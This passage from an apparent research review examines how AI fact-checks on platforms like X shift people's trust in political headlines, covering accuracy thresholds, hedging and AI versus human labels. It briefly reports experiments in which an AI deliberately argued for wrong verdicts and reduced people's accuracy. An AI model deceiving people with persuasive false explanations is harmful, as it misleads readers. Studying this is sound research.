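Each extra point of political distance between reader and chatbot changes the effect on trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × headline distance. The change is slightly positive for a headline that matches the reader's politics, zero when the headline is about two points away, and negative beyond that. For a headline four points away, a chatbot five points from the reader would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than a chatbot one point away. That difference is large compared with the average gain of 0.93, but few combinations of reader, headline and chatbot are so extreme.

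A reader might well discount a politically distant chatbot in this situation because its verdict helps the side it seems to support. The same reasoning would explain the small positive effect for headlines that suit the reader, since the chatbot's verdict then goes against the side it seems to support.

The data support only part of this account, and a chatbot that looks moderate seems to help. The researchers grouped chatbots as close, middling or distant, based on their political distance from the reader, and compared the changes in trust. For distant headlines, middling chatbots did better than distant ones, with a delta of 0.27. Close chatbots did not differ significantly from distant ones, although the equation implies that this gap should be the largest. For headlines closer to the reader's politics, the chatbot's distance made no significant difference.

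The pattern did not appear for false headlines or in the free-choice study. He and colleagues say it was absent from that study because most participants picked a chatbot that shared their politics, leaving few with a politically distant one. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody has replicated the finding. Its p-value is below 0.01, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than once in a hundred tries. But the researchers estimated twelve effects of political distance across their four equations, so one result of that strength is suggestive but not secure.

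The free-choice study also found a political effect, but a different one, on false headlines. He and colleagues report that trust fell less when a false headline suited the reader's politics. But their coefficient is +0.157 per point of distance, which by their own definitions would mean that trust fell less when the headline did not suit the reader. That would be easy to explain, since readers probably distrust such headlines from the start, leaving little room for trust to fall. Because the direction of the effect is in doubt, the result is weak evidence.

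Conservatives and liberals also still differed after using the chatbots. Before the chats, conservatives trusted true headlines from fact-checking sites less than liberals did. After correct verdicts, both groups trusted them more, but the gap remained. In the free-choice study, conservatives also ended up trusting true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press less than liberals did, although the two groups had trusted those equally at the start. The researchers suspect that conservatives were put off by the citations of Snopes and similar sites, which the chatbots had to include when they could. All of these gaps were small.

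*Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted verification, also found little effect of party. It tested two forms of AI help, and the benefit of one seemed to vary with people's politics, but that result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for running two tests.

### Which chatbot people chose

In the free-choice study, most liberals and conservatives picked the chatbot on their own side, but liberals did so more often. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

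The outlets listed may explain part of this. Participants chose a chatbot after seeing examples of each one's sources, and a moderate picking between The Guardian and Breitbart may see The Guardian as closer to ordinary news. More than a third of conservatives seem to have made a similar judgment. A different set of right-leaning outlets could well have produced a more even split, so these percentages are better evidence of how participants saw the two lists than of a general preference for left-leaning AI.

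The right-leaning bot was less accurate than the left-leaning one, mainly on true headlines, so people who chose it received somewhat worse verdicts. The outlets it could search were probably the cause, since both chatbots ran on the same model. People who pick an assistant for its politics also pick its sources, usually without knowing how reliable those sources are.

Participants who chose their own chatbot felt much closer to it politically than participants who were assigned one (delta = 0.54), but its verdicts changed their trust only slightly more. A correct "true" verdict raised trust by 1.09 points in the free-choice study and 0.93 in the assigned-bot study, and a correct "false" verdict lowered it by 0.85 and 0.78 points. The two studies used different participants, so even this small gain may not come from the choice. If political distance were a strong barrier to persuasion, removing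 most of it should have made a bigger difference.

### How much of the shift is real?

The studies by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so we cannot tell how much ratings would have changed anyway. People may change an answer because they have had more time to think, or because being asked again suggests that their first answer was wrong.

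Trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when the chatbot called them true and fell by 0.96 points when it called them false. Second thoughts cannot explain the direction of these changes, so participants were responding to the verdict. The comparison has a weakness, because the chatbots gave very consistent verdicts on each headline. The true headlines they called false were therefore a particular set, probably stranger or harder to confirm than the rest. This is less of a concern because the researchers got the same results when they repeated the analysis accounting for differences between headlines.

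Participants' wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. It would push ratings in the same direction as the verdict, making the effects look larger than they are without changing their sign. A comparison group that received only the verdict, or had a conversation on another subject, would help to separate this wish from real changes of mind.

Experiments with a comparison group also find that people respond to AI fact-checks, but they measured different outcomes. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans false posts with and without labels. An AI label lowered the share of posts that people liked, shared or commented on by 2.3 percentage points, from 57.5%. A shift in trust on a survey may therefore lead to a much smaller change in behavior. Labels are also shorter than conversations,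 so the two results are not directly comparable.

The timing also makes the chatbots look more persuasive, because participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, with the verdict and its reasons still on the screen or fresh in mind. The figures are therefore close to the largest effect such a conversation could have, and they don't show what people believed a week later.

The chatbots' accuracy is the hardest result to generalize to social media. The researchers told both chatbots to cite one or two fact-checking sites when possible, and every false headline came from such a site, so the chatbots could often find the published answer. Many posts on X have no fact-check when someone asks about them. If an assistant were right about 73% of the time, as the simple model in the previous section estimates for Grok, and firmly wrong the rest of the time, the earlier calculation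 would give a gain of 0.87 points instead of 1.15. The assistant would still help on average, but more than a quarter of its verdicts would move people's beliefs in the wrong direction.

These conditions may explain why *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found no average gain from an older ChatGPT that could not search the web.

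### Why Grok's name mattered when the chatbots' slant barely did

Participants in the assigned-bot study could usually tell which way a chatbot leaned, but this hardly affected them. In the survey experiment on Grok, responses split by party when participants learned which company's model had written the check. Both results can be right, because knowing a chatbot's political slant is different from knowing which company made it.

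Nobody had heard of the chatbots that He and colleagues built or seen a politician attack them, and no famous person owned them. Grok, however, belongs to Elon Musk, and many Americans already have a strong opinion of him, so a reader who sees Grok's name may be judging Musk.

An AI can become less persuasive when people associate it with the other political party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that a government's budget works like a household's. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the view that most economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party's sources. In the strongest version, they also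 saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points after the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) from 16% to 40%. The milder warning, which had no photograph, reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the strong warning.

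The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it was no stronger among people who disliked the other party most. It also did not depend on how much people trusted AI in general. In the conversations, people who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, which looks more like defending their side than ignoring a source they consider unreliable.

These results support the idea that the political associations of Grok's name make it less persuasive to Democrats. ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive power even after the strong warning, which suggests that Grok would likely keep most of its influence on Democrats if its name has a similar effect. The comparison is limited, though, because ChatGPT was arguing about economic policy, not checking a post, and a warning read minutes earlier is different from an opinion formed over years.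 The experiment also never linked ChatGPT to the participant's own party, so it cannot show whether Grok's name makes it more persuasive to Republicans.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that the split over Grok comes from Republicans trusting its name and owner, rather than from answers that favour them. *AI's Political Architecture*, by a researcher who studied Americans' perceptions of AI with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that people rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions as the most left-wing of any major model. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a comparison where Grok, like ChatGPT, rejected the claim that Trump is truthful. The data from X also showed that Grok rated posts by Republicans as false more often than posts by Democrats.

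Grok changes with each version, however. In the election study that Begeek described, a newer version mostly recommended Republicans, so Grok's answers may since have moved closer to its reputation.

He and colleagues suggest that the results reflect the machine heuristic, many people's habit of assuming that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. Readers may apply this habit to a chatbot with an unfamiliar design even when its sources lean to one side, because they still see a machine weighing evidence. Grok's name could weaken the habit by reminding readers of the person behind the chatbot, whereas Perplexity's name would not, since few people connect it with a politician or a cause. This explanation fits all the results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

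The form of the check may also matter. A long conversation gives people reasons and sources with little effort on their part, which makes them depend less on clues such as who is speaking. A short reply leaves them with little else to go on. But even when people get plenty of reasons, they still consider which side they think the AI is on. The participants who talked to ChatGPT about economics had three rounds of argument, and a political warning still cut its influence by more than a quarter.

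The design of the chatbots also limited how political they could be. Both had to consult fact-checking sites and gave the correct verdict on most headlines. A conservative who used the left bot therefore usually got the verdict the right bot would have given, though the wording and newspapers differed. On X, by contrast, Grok and Perplexity often disagree. The studies show that people accept a correct verdict from a chatbot with the opposite slant, but they provide little evidence about how people respond when chatbots with opposite slants contradict each other.

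Finally, the two results may be closer than they look. A party split can be statistically clear without being large, and He and colleagues did find that people moved slightly further when a chatbot shared their politics. In both sets of experiments, the average participant moved towards the verdict. The explanation based on the assistant's name has the best support, because the political signal was what changed in the experiments on Grok and ChatGPT. It also implies that each party's opinion of an assistant can shift quickly when its owner or critics turn it into a political symbol, even if the quality of its answers stays the same.

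## What happens when the AI is wrong or unsure?

People tend to move towards an AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong, so wrong verdicts can cancel out the benefit of right ones. An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues with an older version of ChatGPT, which found no average gain, shows how this can happen.

### An early ChatGPT as a fact-checker

The experiment tested 2,159 Americans using 40 real political headlines. Half the headlines were true and half false, and equal numbers favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers divided both groups into four conditions. The control condition showed only the headlines. In the forced condition, ChatGPT's answer appeared beneath every headline, and in the optional condition people could click to see it. The fourth condition showed a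 fact-check written by a person.

To get ChatGPT's answers, the researchers entered each headline once, in January 2023, and asked whether it was likely to be true. The model was GPT-3.5, which could not search the web. Its answers were:

| | "True" | "False" | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. The researchers suspect this was partly because the false headlines were older and so more likely to be in its training data. Prompts that forced it to choose between "true" and "false" did not make it more accurate overall.

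In the control condition, people believed true headlines about 39 percentage points more often than false ones. This gap, which measures discernment, was 4.5 points smaller in the forced condition (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points smaller to 0.9 points larger). The drop may be due to chance, but a gain of more than about a point is unlikely. Discernment hardly changed in the optional condition. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing.

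Almost all of the gain from human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. Even clear human corrections barely changed belief in false headlines, so ChatGPT's ability to identify them was of little use in this experiment. People needed confirmation of true headlines, but ChatGPT confirmed only three.

ChatGPT also did harm in two situations. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points, an example of the tainted truth effect. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over all 20 true and 20 false headlines, these two changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment. Willingness to share followed a similar but not identical pattern, rising by 11 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed and by 10 points for false ones that it was unsure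 about.

The effect of mislabelling is fairly secure, because later experiments found it too. The evidence for the effect of unsure answers on false headlines is much weaker, because it comes from two headlines and an analysis the researchers had not planned.

The comparison with human fact-checks also needs care. The researchers added that condition a year later, at reviewers' request, and recruitment may have differed. The human checks always opened with a clear and correct verdict, so the experiment compared reliable fact-checks with unreliable ones as much as it compared people with AI. The results also describe unusually attentive readers, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check, which was at least half of the recruits in nearly every condition.

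### People who chose to see the check

In the optional condition, about half of the people opened nearly all of the checks (37 of 40 on average), while the rest opened seven or eight. Across everyone, the average was slightly more than half.

People who opened a check were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines than people who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every type.

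This doesn't necessarily mean that reading the checks made people more gullible, because they chose which checks to open. People in the optional condition opened about half of the checks, so if opening one had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, average belief in those headlines across the condition would have been well above the control group's. It was only about half a point higher.

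The difference therefore comes almost entirely from who clicked and on what. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. On social media, most people who see an AI fact-check either asked for it or followed a thread to reach it, so counting the beliefs of people who use an assistant cannot show how the assistant affected them.

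### Would a better model have helped?

The version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested was no longer available by the time they published the study in the journal PNAS in December 2024. Current assistants can search the web, and later experiments by Renault and colleagues and by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, found gains with better models.

He and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference between their results and the earlier ones. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could question a live chatbot instead of reading a screenshot.

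Better accuracy alone probably does not explain the difference. If people had responded to ChatGPT's 40 answers as participants in the assigned-bot study responded to the same verdicts, treating "unsure" as "unverifiable", trust in true headlines would have fallen by about 0.46 points on the five-point scale and trust in false ones by about 0.75. Discernment would have risen by 0.29 points, despite ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines. The screenshots apparently persuaded people less than the conversations did. The newer study's effects may also look larger because it had no comparison group.

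### How accurate does an AI fact-check need to be?

The assigned-bot study makes it possible to estimate how often an AI must be right before it does more good than harm. If an assistant is right with probability p on both kinds of headline, the study's average trust changes for right and wrong verdicts combine to give:

true headlines: 0.93p − 0.96(1 − p)

false headlines: −0.78p + 0.45(1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in discernment:

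1.71p − 1.41(1 − p)

This is zero when p is about 0.45. The table shows the result for that accuracy and two higher ones.

| Accuracy | Trust in true headlines | Trust in false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.11 | −0.10 | about 0 |
| 55% | +0.08 | −0.23 | +0.31 |
| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 | +1.40 |

At 45% accuracy, the AI lowers trust in true and false headlines equally, so people become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. At 55%, they become slightly better at it. That is close to the lower of Grok's two published rates of agreement with fact-checkers, though Grok's true accuracy is probably higher. At 90%, near the best that He and colleagues' chatbots achieved, the improvement is more than four times as large. In the free-choice study, the break-even point is slightly lower, at about 40%.

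The break-even point is oddly below 50%. An assistant that chose its verdicts by coin toss would provide no information, yet the formula gives it a gain of 0.15 points. This is because wrong "true" verdicts moved people less than any other firm verdict. If wrong verdicts had moved people as far as right ones, the break-even point would be 50%. People may have resisted some wrong verdicts because the headlines looked false or the evidence was thin. The gap may also reflect which headlines the chatbots got wrong. Those headlines were probably unusual, and a wrong verdict on an ordinary one might have a larger or smaller effect.

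The calculation also leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and assumes that people respond to each verdict in the same way no matter how often the assistant is wrong. It also assumes equal accuracy on true and false headlines, which GPT-3.5 did not have. Without that assumption, ten extra points of accuracy on true headlines add 0.19 points to discernment, while ten extra points on false headlines add 0.12. A checker that identifies false headlines well but often fails to confirm true ones is therefore weak on the headlines where accuracy improves discernment more.

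Some true headlines also lose trust even when the average effect is a gain. At 90% accuracy, the AI still mislabels one true headline in ten, which lowers trust in that headline by about a point. The correct labels on the other nine don't help someone whose accurate report of a crime or an election result is mislabeled.

### Can readers tell when the AI is wrong?

Research on warning labels for headlines suggests that people often don't notice errors. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 participants, who relied on labels to decide whether to trust news even when the labels were mistaken. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible because humans write most of the labels people usually see, and most of those labels are correct. The same habit could be harmful when a less reliable source produces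 the labels.

A model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, so explanations may not help readers catch its mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims with a language model or a search engine. Those who used the model relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, a 2024 experiment, the AI argued for the wrong verdict on purpose. People's ratings of headlines were 14 percentage points less accurate than when they had no AI feedback. Deliberate deception is a harsher test than an honest mistake, but in both cases the reader sees much the same thing, a confident argument for a false conclusion.

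*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on whether people learn to discount an assistant that is always wrong. The researchers gave participants questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

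Most people who read an AI fact-check on X are in the second situation, because nobody tells them later whether the answer was right. Still, the experiment probably overstates how easily people fall for a wrong fact-check, because the researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and people had no strong political reasons to resist it. In the first two experiments, the last question was also one the participant felt unsure about.

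People do resist AI advice in other settings, though they are not very good at choosing when. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on decisions such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were more likely to switch when the AI was right, but they still rejected most of its correct advice.

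Both results can be true because people received different kinds of advice. Much of the advice in the reanalysed data was just a recommendation or a probability, while Jones and colleagues' assistant argued for its answers in conversation, which persuaded people more than a static hint did. A public reply from Grok, with a verdict and a few sentences of reasons, falls somewhere between the two.

To avoid this problem, Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was less accurate than giving advice when the AI was wrong, because people judging alone tended to make the same mistakes, but the AI was right in 77% of cases. A platform could use it to decide which posts to label, but an individual reader asking Grok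 a question has no second person to consult.

### Detail and tone

The wording of an AI's answer also affects how much it changes people's judgments. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested this by having 304 Americans judge factual claims and statements of opinion before and after reading an AI's answer. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be left at 50, so they had to take a side.

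The researchers wrote six versions of each answer. A short version contained one source and one key fact, while a detailed version contained at least two of each and at least two statistics. Both came in three tones. The hedged tone used phrases such as "I'm not sure", the confident tone used words such as "undoubtedly", and the neutral tone used neither. For factual claims, the AI's answer was always correct, although participants did not know this.

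Detailed answers moved people further towards the AI's position and roughly doubled the odds that they would switch sides. Neutral answers moved beliefs furthest towards the AI's position, by an average of 15.6 points across both tasks, compared with 13.2 for confident answers and 10.6 for hedged ones. Neutral answers also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but confident answers did not clearly do so. Some readers may have found the strong language in the confident answers suspicious.

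After a correct answer from the AI, the share of people on the correct side of the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so one final judgment in five was still wrong. Part of the reason is that people sometimes moved away from the AI's position, which happened in 19.3% of trials across both tasks. Wu and colleagues counted 553 such moves after hedged answers, 429 after neutral ones and 425 after confident ones, out of about 2,400 trials for each tone. Many of these people had misunderstood the answer. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of trials, and they moved away from its actual position in three-quarters of those trials, compared with 13% of the others.

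Hedging makes an AI fact-checker's correct answers less effective, but a weaker effect would be an advantage when the answer is wrong. The experiment didn't test this because it included no wrong answers to factual claims. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which first-person phrases of doubt made people rely less on an AI's mistakes. Hedging therefore helps if the AI hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it weakens the effect of good and bad answers alike.

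Even well-placed hedging offers limited protection against wrong verdicts. In one experiment, hedged answers moved beliefs about two-thirds as far as neutral ones. If the same is true of wrong answers, adding "I'm not sure" to a false verdict would still leave most of its influence. The claims in the experiment were mostly matters of general knowledge, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and people may respond differently to doubts about a political post.

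### What should an assistant say when evidence is missing?

Unlike a hedged verdict, an "unverifiable" verdict doesn't lean towards true or false, and the evidence on how people respond to such answers is contradictory. In the ChatGPT experiment, an unsure answer raised belief in false headlines. In both of He and colleagues' studies, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, but it raised trust in true headlines in one study and lowered it in the other.

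The results may conflict partly because the chatbots were unsure for different reasons. ChatGPT had no web access, and its unsure answers often described the event as possible before adding that it had no information. A reader could take that as mild support. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study labeled a claim "unverifiable" after searching the news and finding nothing conclusive, which is a reason for doubt because an important event usually gets news coverage. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the wording alone, and both sets of results rest on few answers.

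An assistant must also decide when to answer "unverifiable" instead of true or false. The trust changes that He and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how sure it should be before giving a verdict. In the assigned-bot study, "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines slightly more than in false ones, so discernment fell by 0.14 points. A verdict of true or false does better than that if it has more than about a 41% chance of being right. In the free-choice study, "unverifiable" raised discernment by 0.85 points, which raises the threshold to about 66%. The range is too wide for a precise rule, but it suggests that an assistant that withholds every verdict until it is nearly certain would lose many useful corrections and confirmations, as ChatGPT did with 13 of the 20 true headlines. Some errors also do more harm than others, and there is a good case for a higher threshold when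 a wrong "false" could discredit an accurate report of an attack.

When an assistant cannot reach a verdict, it should say why. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) makes this case for professional fact-checkers, who need to know which pieces of evidence conflict so that they can investigate them. The paper's method finds passages that agree or disagree and builds the explanation around them. Explaining the uncertainty would also help ordinary readers, because "unverifiable" alone could mean that the event happened but a detail is in doubt, as when two news agencies report different death tolls, or that the event itself is in doubt, as when no news outlet has reported it.

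The effect of an uncertainty signal also depends on which part of the answer it is attached to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals attached to individual tokens (words or parts of words), to the relations an answer states, and to the whole answer. Signals on tokens made people agree with the AI more often. The other two did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Signals on relations also led people to do fewer internet searches and check fewer links, so a display that seems more open about uncertainty can make people feel less need to check for themselves.

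General warnings are a poor substitute for specific ones. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* tested two banners above a page of search results. Google's own banner, which warned that results were changing quickly, had no effect on trust. A banner about the reputation of sources lowered people's average trust rating for accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. A permanent reminder that "AI can make mistakes" could likewise have no effect or make people trust accurate answers less, since it doesn't tell them which answers to doubt.

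Telling people to look it up themselves is also risky. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* compared two groups who judged the same articles within the same 24 hours, with only one group encouraged to search online first. It found that searching can make false articles more believable. An assistant that has found no reliable source would do better to say what it searched for than to tell readers to repeat the search.

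AI models check claims more reliably when they can draw on published fact-checks. In the PolitiFact test, DeVerna and colleagues let the models answer "not enough information" and measured their other verdicts with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 without help, and the best reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's own verdict, however, so the high score mainly shows that a model can find and repeat an existing fact-check. An assistant that does this should name the fact-checker. When a claim is new and nobody has checked it, the assistant has to weigh the reports itself, and saying plainly what it found and failed to find will be more useful than a confident guess.

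## Does it matter whether a correction is said to come from an AI or a person?

On average, it matters only a little. In most experiments that change only the source label, people respond about as much to a correction credited to an AI as to one credited to a fact-checker. People who distrust journalists tend to respond more to the one credited to an AI.

### Two beliefs about machines

Readers scrolling through a feed seldom check the evidence behind a correction, because it is quicker to judge whether that kind of source is usually right. People commonly judge AI in one of two ways.

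The machine heuristic, which He and colleagues used to explain their results, is the belief that machines are objective. People who rely on it may accept an AI's verdict because they see software as nonpartisan. Researchers also describe a negative version, the assumption that machines lack the human judgment needed to weigh conflicting evidence, and the same person can hold both beliefs.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested both beliefs with 291 American adults, who saw six headlines laid out as social media posts. They told some participants that an AI had checked the posts and told others that people had. They also varied the reason given for calling a post false. An evidence-based check pointed to information that contradicted the post, a feature-based check pointed to suspicious wording, and a "black box" check gave no reason.

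Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* found that participants trusted the two about equally. It explains this by two beliefs that cancelled out. Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale wording, and that people were better at comparing evidence from several sources. They were more likely to think that a machine lacks judgment when the check was evidence-based, as Grok's replies usually are. But they understood evidence-based checks better than feature-based ones, and they preferred some explanation to none.

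"Equally" here means only that the experiment found no large difference. With about 145 people per source, it had a good chance of detecting a gap of at least a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Most gaps in larger experiments are smaller.

Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 participants corrections credited to a person, an AI or both together. The AI and joint labels triggered the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, more strongly than the human label did. But participants rated the AI's corrections lower in quality and had a more negative attitude towards them, while the joint label raised perceived quality.

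### Four warnings on the same false posts

Liao and Zhang's teams mostly asked what people thought of the checker or the correction. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) measured whether people still trusted the false post. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each scrolled through eight recent posts, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. The other four groups saw a warning on every false post and none on the true ones. Each group's warnings were credited to a different source: the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

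The AI's warning lowered trust in the false posts by about 0.29 points on a five-point scale, the fact-checkers' by 0.24, other users' by 0.22 and the platform's by 0.20. The chatbots that He and colleagues built lowered trust by 0.78 points or more, but their study had no comparison group.

The AI's small lead could be due to chance. Its advantages over the platform and over other users were statistically significant when Horne tested them separately. But five conditions make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Neither advantage was significant after a correction for this. The AI's lead over fact-checkers was not significant even before the correction.

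The source of the warning made even less difference to sharing. Warnings from the AI, fact-checkers and the platform all lowered people's stated intention to share false posts by about the same small amount, and warnings from other users had no reliable effect. Most participants were already unwilling to share anything, which left little room for a reduction.

The source mattered much more among people who distrusted the news media. Horne scored each participant's trust in news organisations from −6 to 6, using questions about their ability, goodwill and integrity. The typical participant scored −1. The fitted equations for the change in trust in false posts, on a scale from −4 to 4 that adds up all four posts, were:

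fact-checker warning: −0.562 − 0.085 × trust in news

AI warning: −0.601 − 0.010 × trust in news

The table shows what these equations imply for three readers.

| Reader's trust in news organisations | Fact-checker warning | AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (strong distrust) | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| −1 (typical) | −0.48 | −0.59 |
| +3 (fairly high trust) | −0.82 | −0.63 |

A fact-checker's warning loses most of its effect on readers who strongly distrust the news, while an AI's warning works about equally well on everyone. Among participants with trust scores below zero, the AI's warning was significantly more effective than each of the other three. Among the rest, all four warnings worked about equally well, so the fact-checkers' lead in the bottom row may be due to chance. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media."

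The average advantage of an AI label therefore depends on who is in the sample. Horne's participants tended to distrust the news, and this advantage would probably shrink or disappear among people who trusted the news more.

People drawn to conspiracy theories may respond similarly. In *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 506 participants on news about such theories. An AI fact-checker could bring the machine heuristic to mind for the participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies, making them more willing to act against the false story. The researchers suggest this is because people who suspect conspiracies distrust other people.

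### Republicans and false claims by President Trump

Republicans are an obvious group to test for the same pattern, since 70% of them told the Pew Research Center in 2019 that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Hegemann cites that figure as a reason for testing only Republicans in her preregistered experiment, which ran in September 2025.

The 1,450 participants used a simulated feed that resembled Facebook, where they could react to posts, repost them or comment. Each saw 17 posts by invented users who seemed to be fellow Republicans and who endorsed real statements by Trump. Twelve of the statements were false or misleading and five were true. Each false post had an equal chance of carrying no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users or AI. Hegemann also randomised the names, pictures and numbers of reactions on the posts.

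Labels of any kind lowered engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points on average, but the effect depended on the source.

| Label on a false post | Share of posts people engaged with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | |
| Fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

Of 1,000 Republicans who each saw one of these posts, about 575 would engage with it if it had no label, 565 if it had a fact-checker's label and 552 if it had an AI's. The 1.3-percentage-point gap between AI and fact-checkers was statistically significant, and remained so when Hegemann weighted the sample to match the Republican population and when she controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and education. Labels from other users also reduced engagement more than fact-checkers' labels did, but that difference did not remain significant in those checks. Only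 AI labels reliably reduced engagement more than fact-checkers' labels.

Hegemann had predicted the opposite, registering in advance that she expected AI labels to do worse than both of the others. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), a summary of the study, she suggests a possible explanation, that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users.

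Her conclusion that fact-checkers' labels do not influence Republicans goes too far. Her estimate of 1.0 points has a margin of error of about one point, so the true effect could be between zero and two points. When she included the 241 participants who had not engaged with any post, the fact-checkers' labels reduced engagement by a statistically significant 1.5 points. This result is hard to interpret, though, because adding people who never engage should lower the baseline to about 48%, but she reports 53.3%.

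The labels also helped people tell true posts from false ones. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts only 1.5 points more often than with false ones. The gap widened to 4.4 points with labels, mostly because participants engaged less with false posts.

These results apply to Republicans looking at posts from their own side. The experiment included no Democrats and no false claims that favoured Democrats, so it cannot show whether AI labels have the same advantage with other people or other posts. The sample was also better educated, more female and younger than Republicans in general, with 34% of participants aged 50 or older, compared with 65% of all Republicans.

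### Why an older experiment found the reverse

Hegemann based her prediction on an experiment that Yaqub and colleagues published in 2020. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Americans saw 12 headlines, with a red warning beneath those that were false or satirical. The warning attributed to fact-checkers read "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news", and the one attributed to AI began "Computer algorithms using AI".

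Participants said they would share 43% fewer of the flagged headlines when the warning came from fact-checkers, and 22% fewer when it came from AI. With the AI warning, Democrats intended to share 40% fewer of the headlines, while Republicans intended to share 8.1% more.

The results of an experiment described in University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) also differ from Hegemann's. Shan, Thatcher and Wattal showed 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom news posts about topics such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post had been checked by an AI, by a person or not at all, and came from an outlet with either a high or a low reputation. AI corrections lowered belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the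 outlet's reputation.

Putting the experiments in order of their data shows how the response of conservatives has changed.

| Data from | Source | How conservatives responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | NYU Tandon | Shared more with an AI label, less with a fact-checker's |
| 2020 and 2022 news | University of Colorado Boulder | About the same to AI and people |
| May 2023 | Horne | Trusted false posts less with any label; AI's beat the platform's |
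| September 2025 | Hegemann | Engaged less with an AI label than with a fact-checker's |

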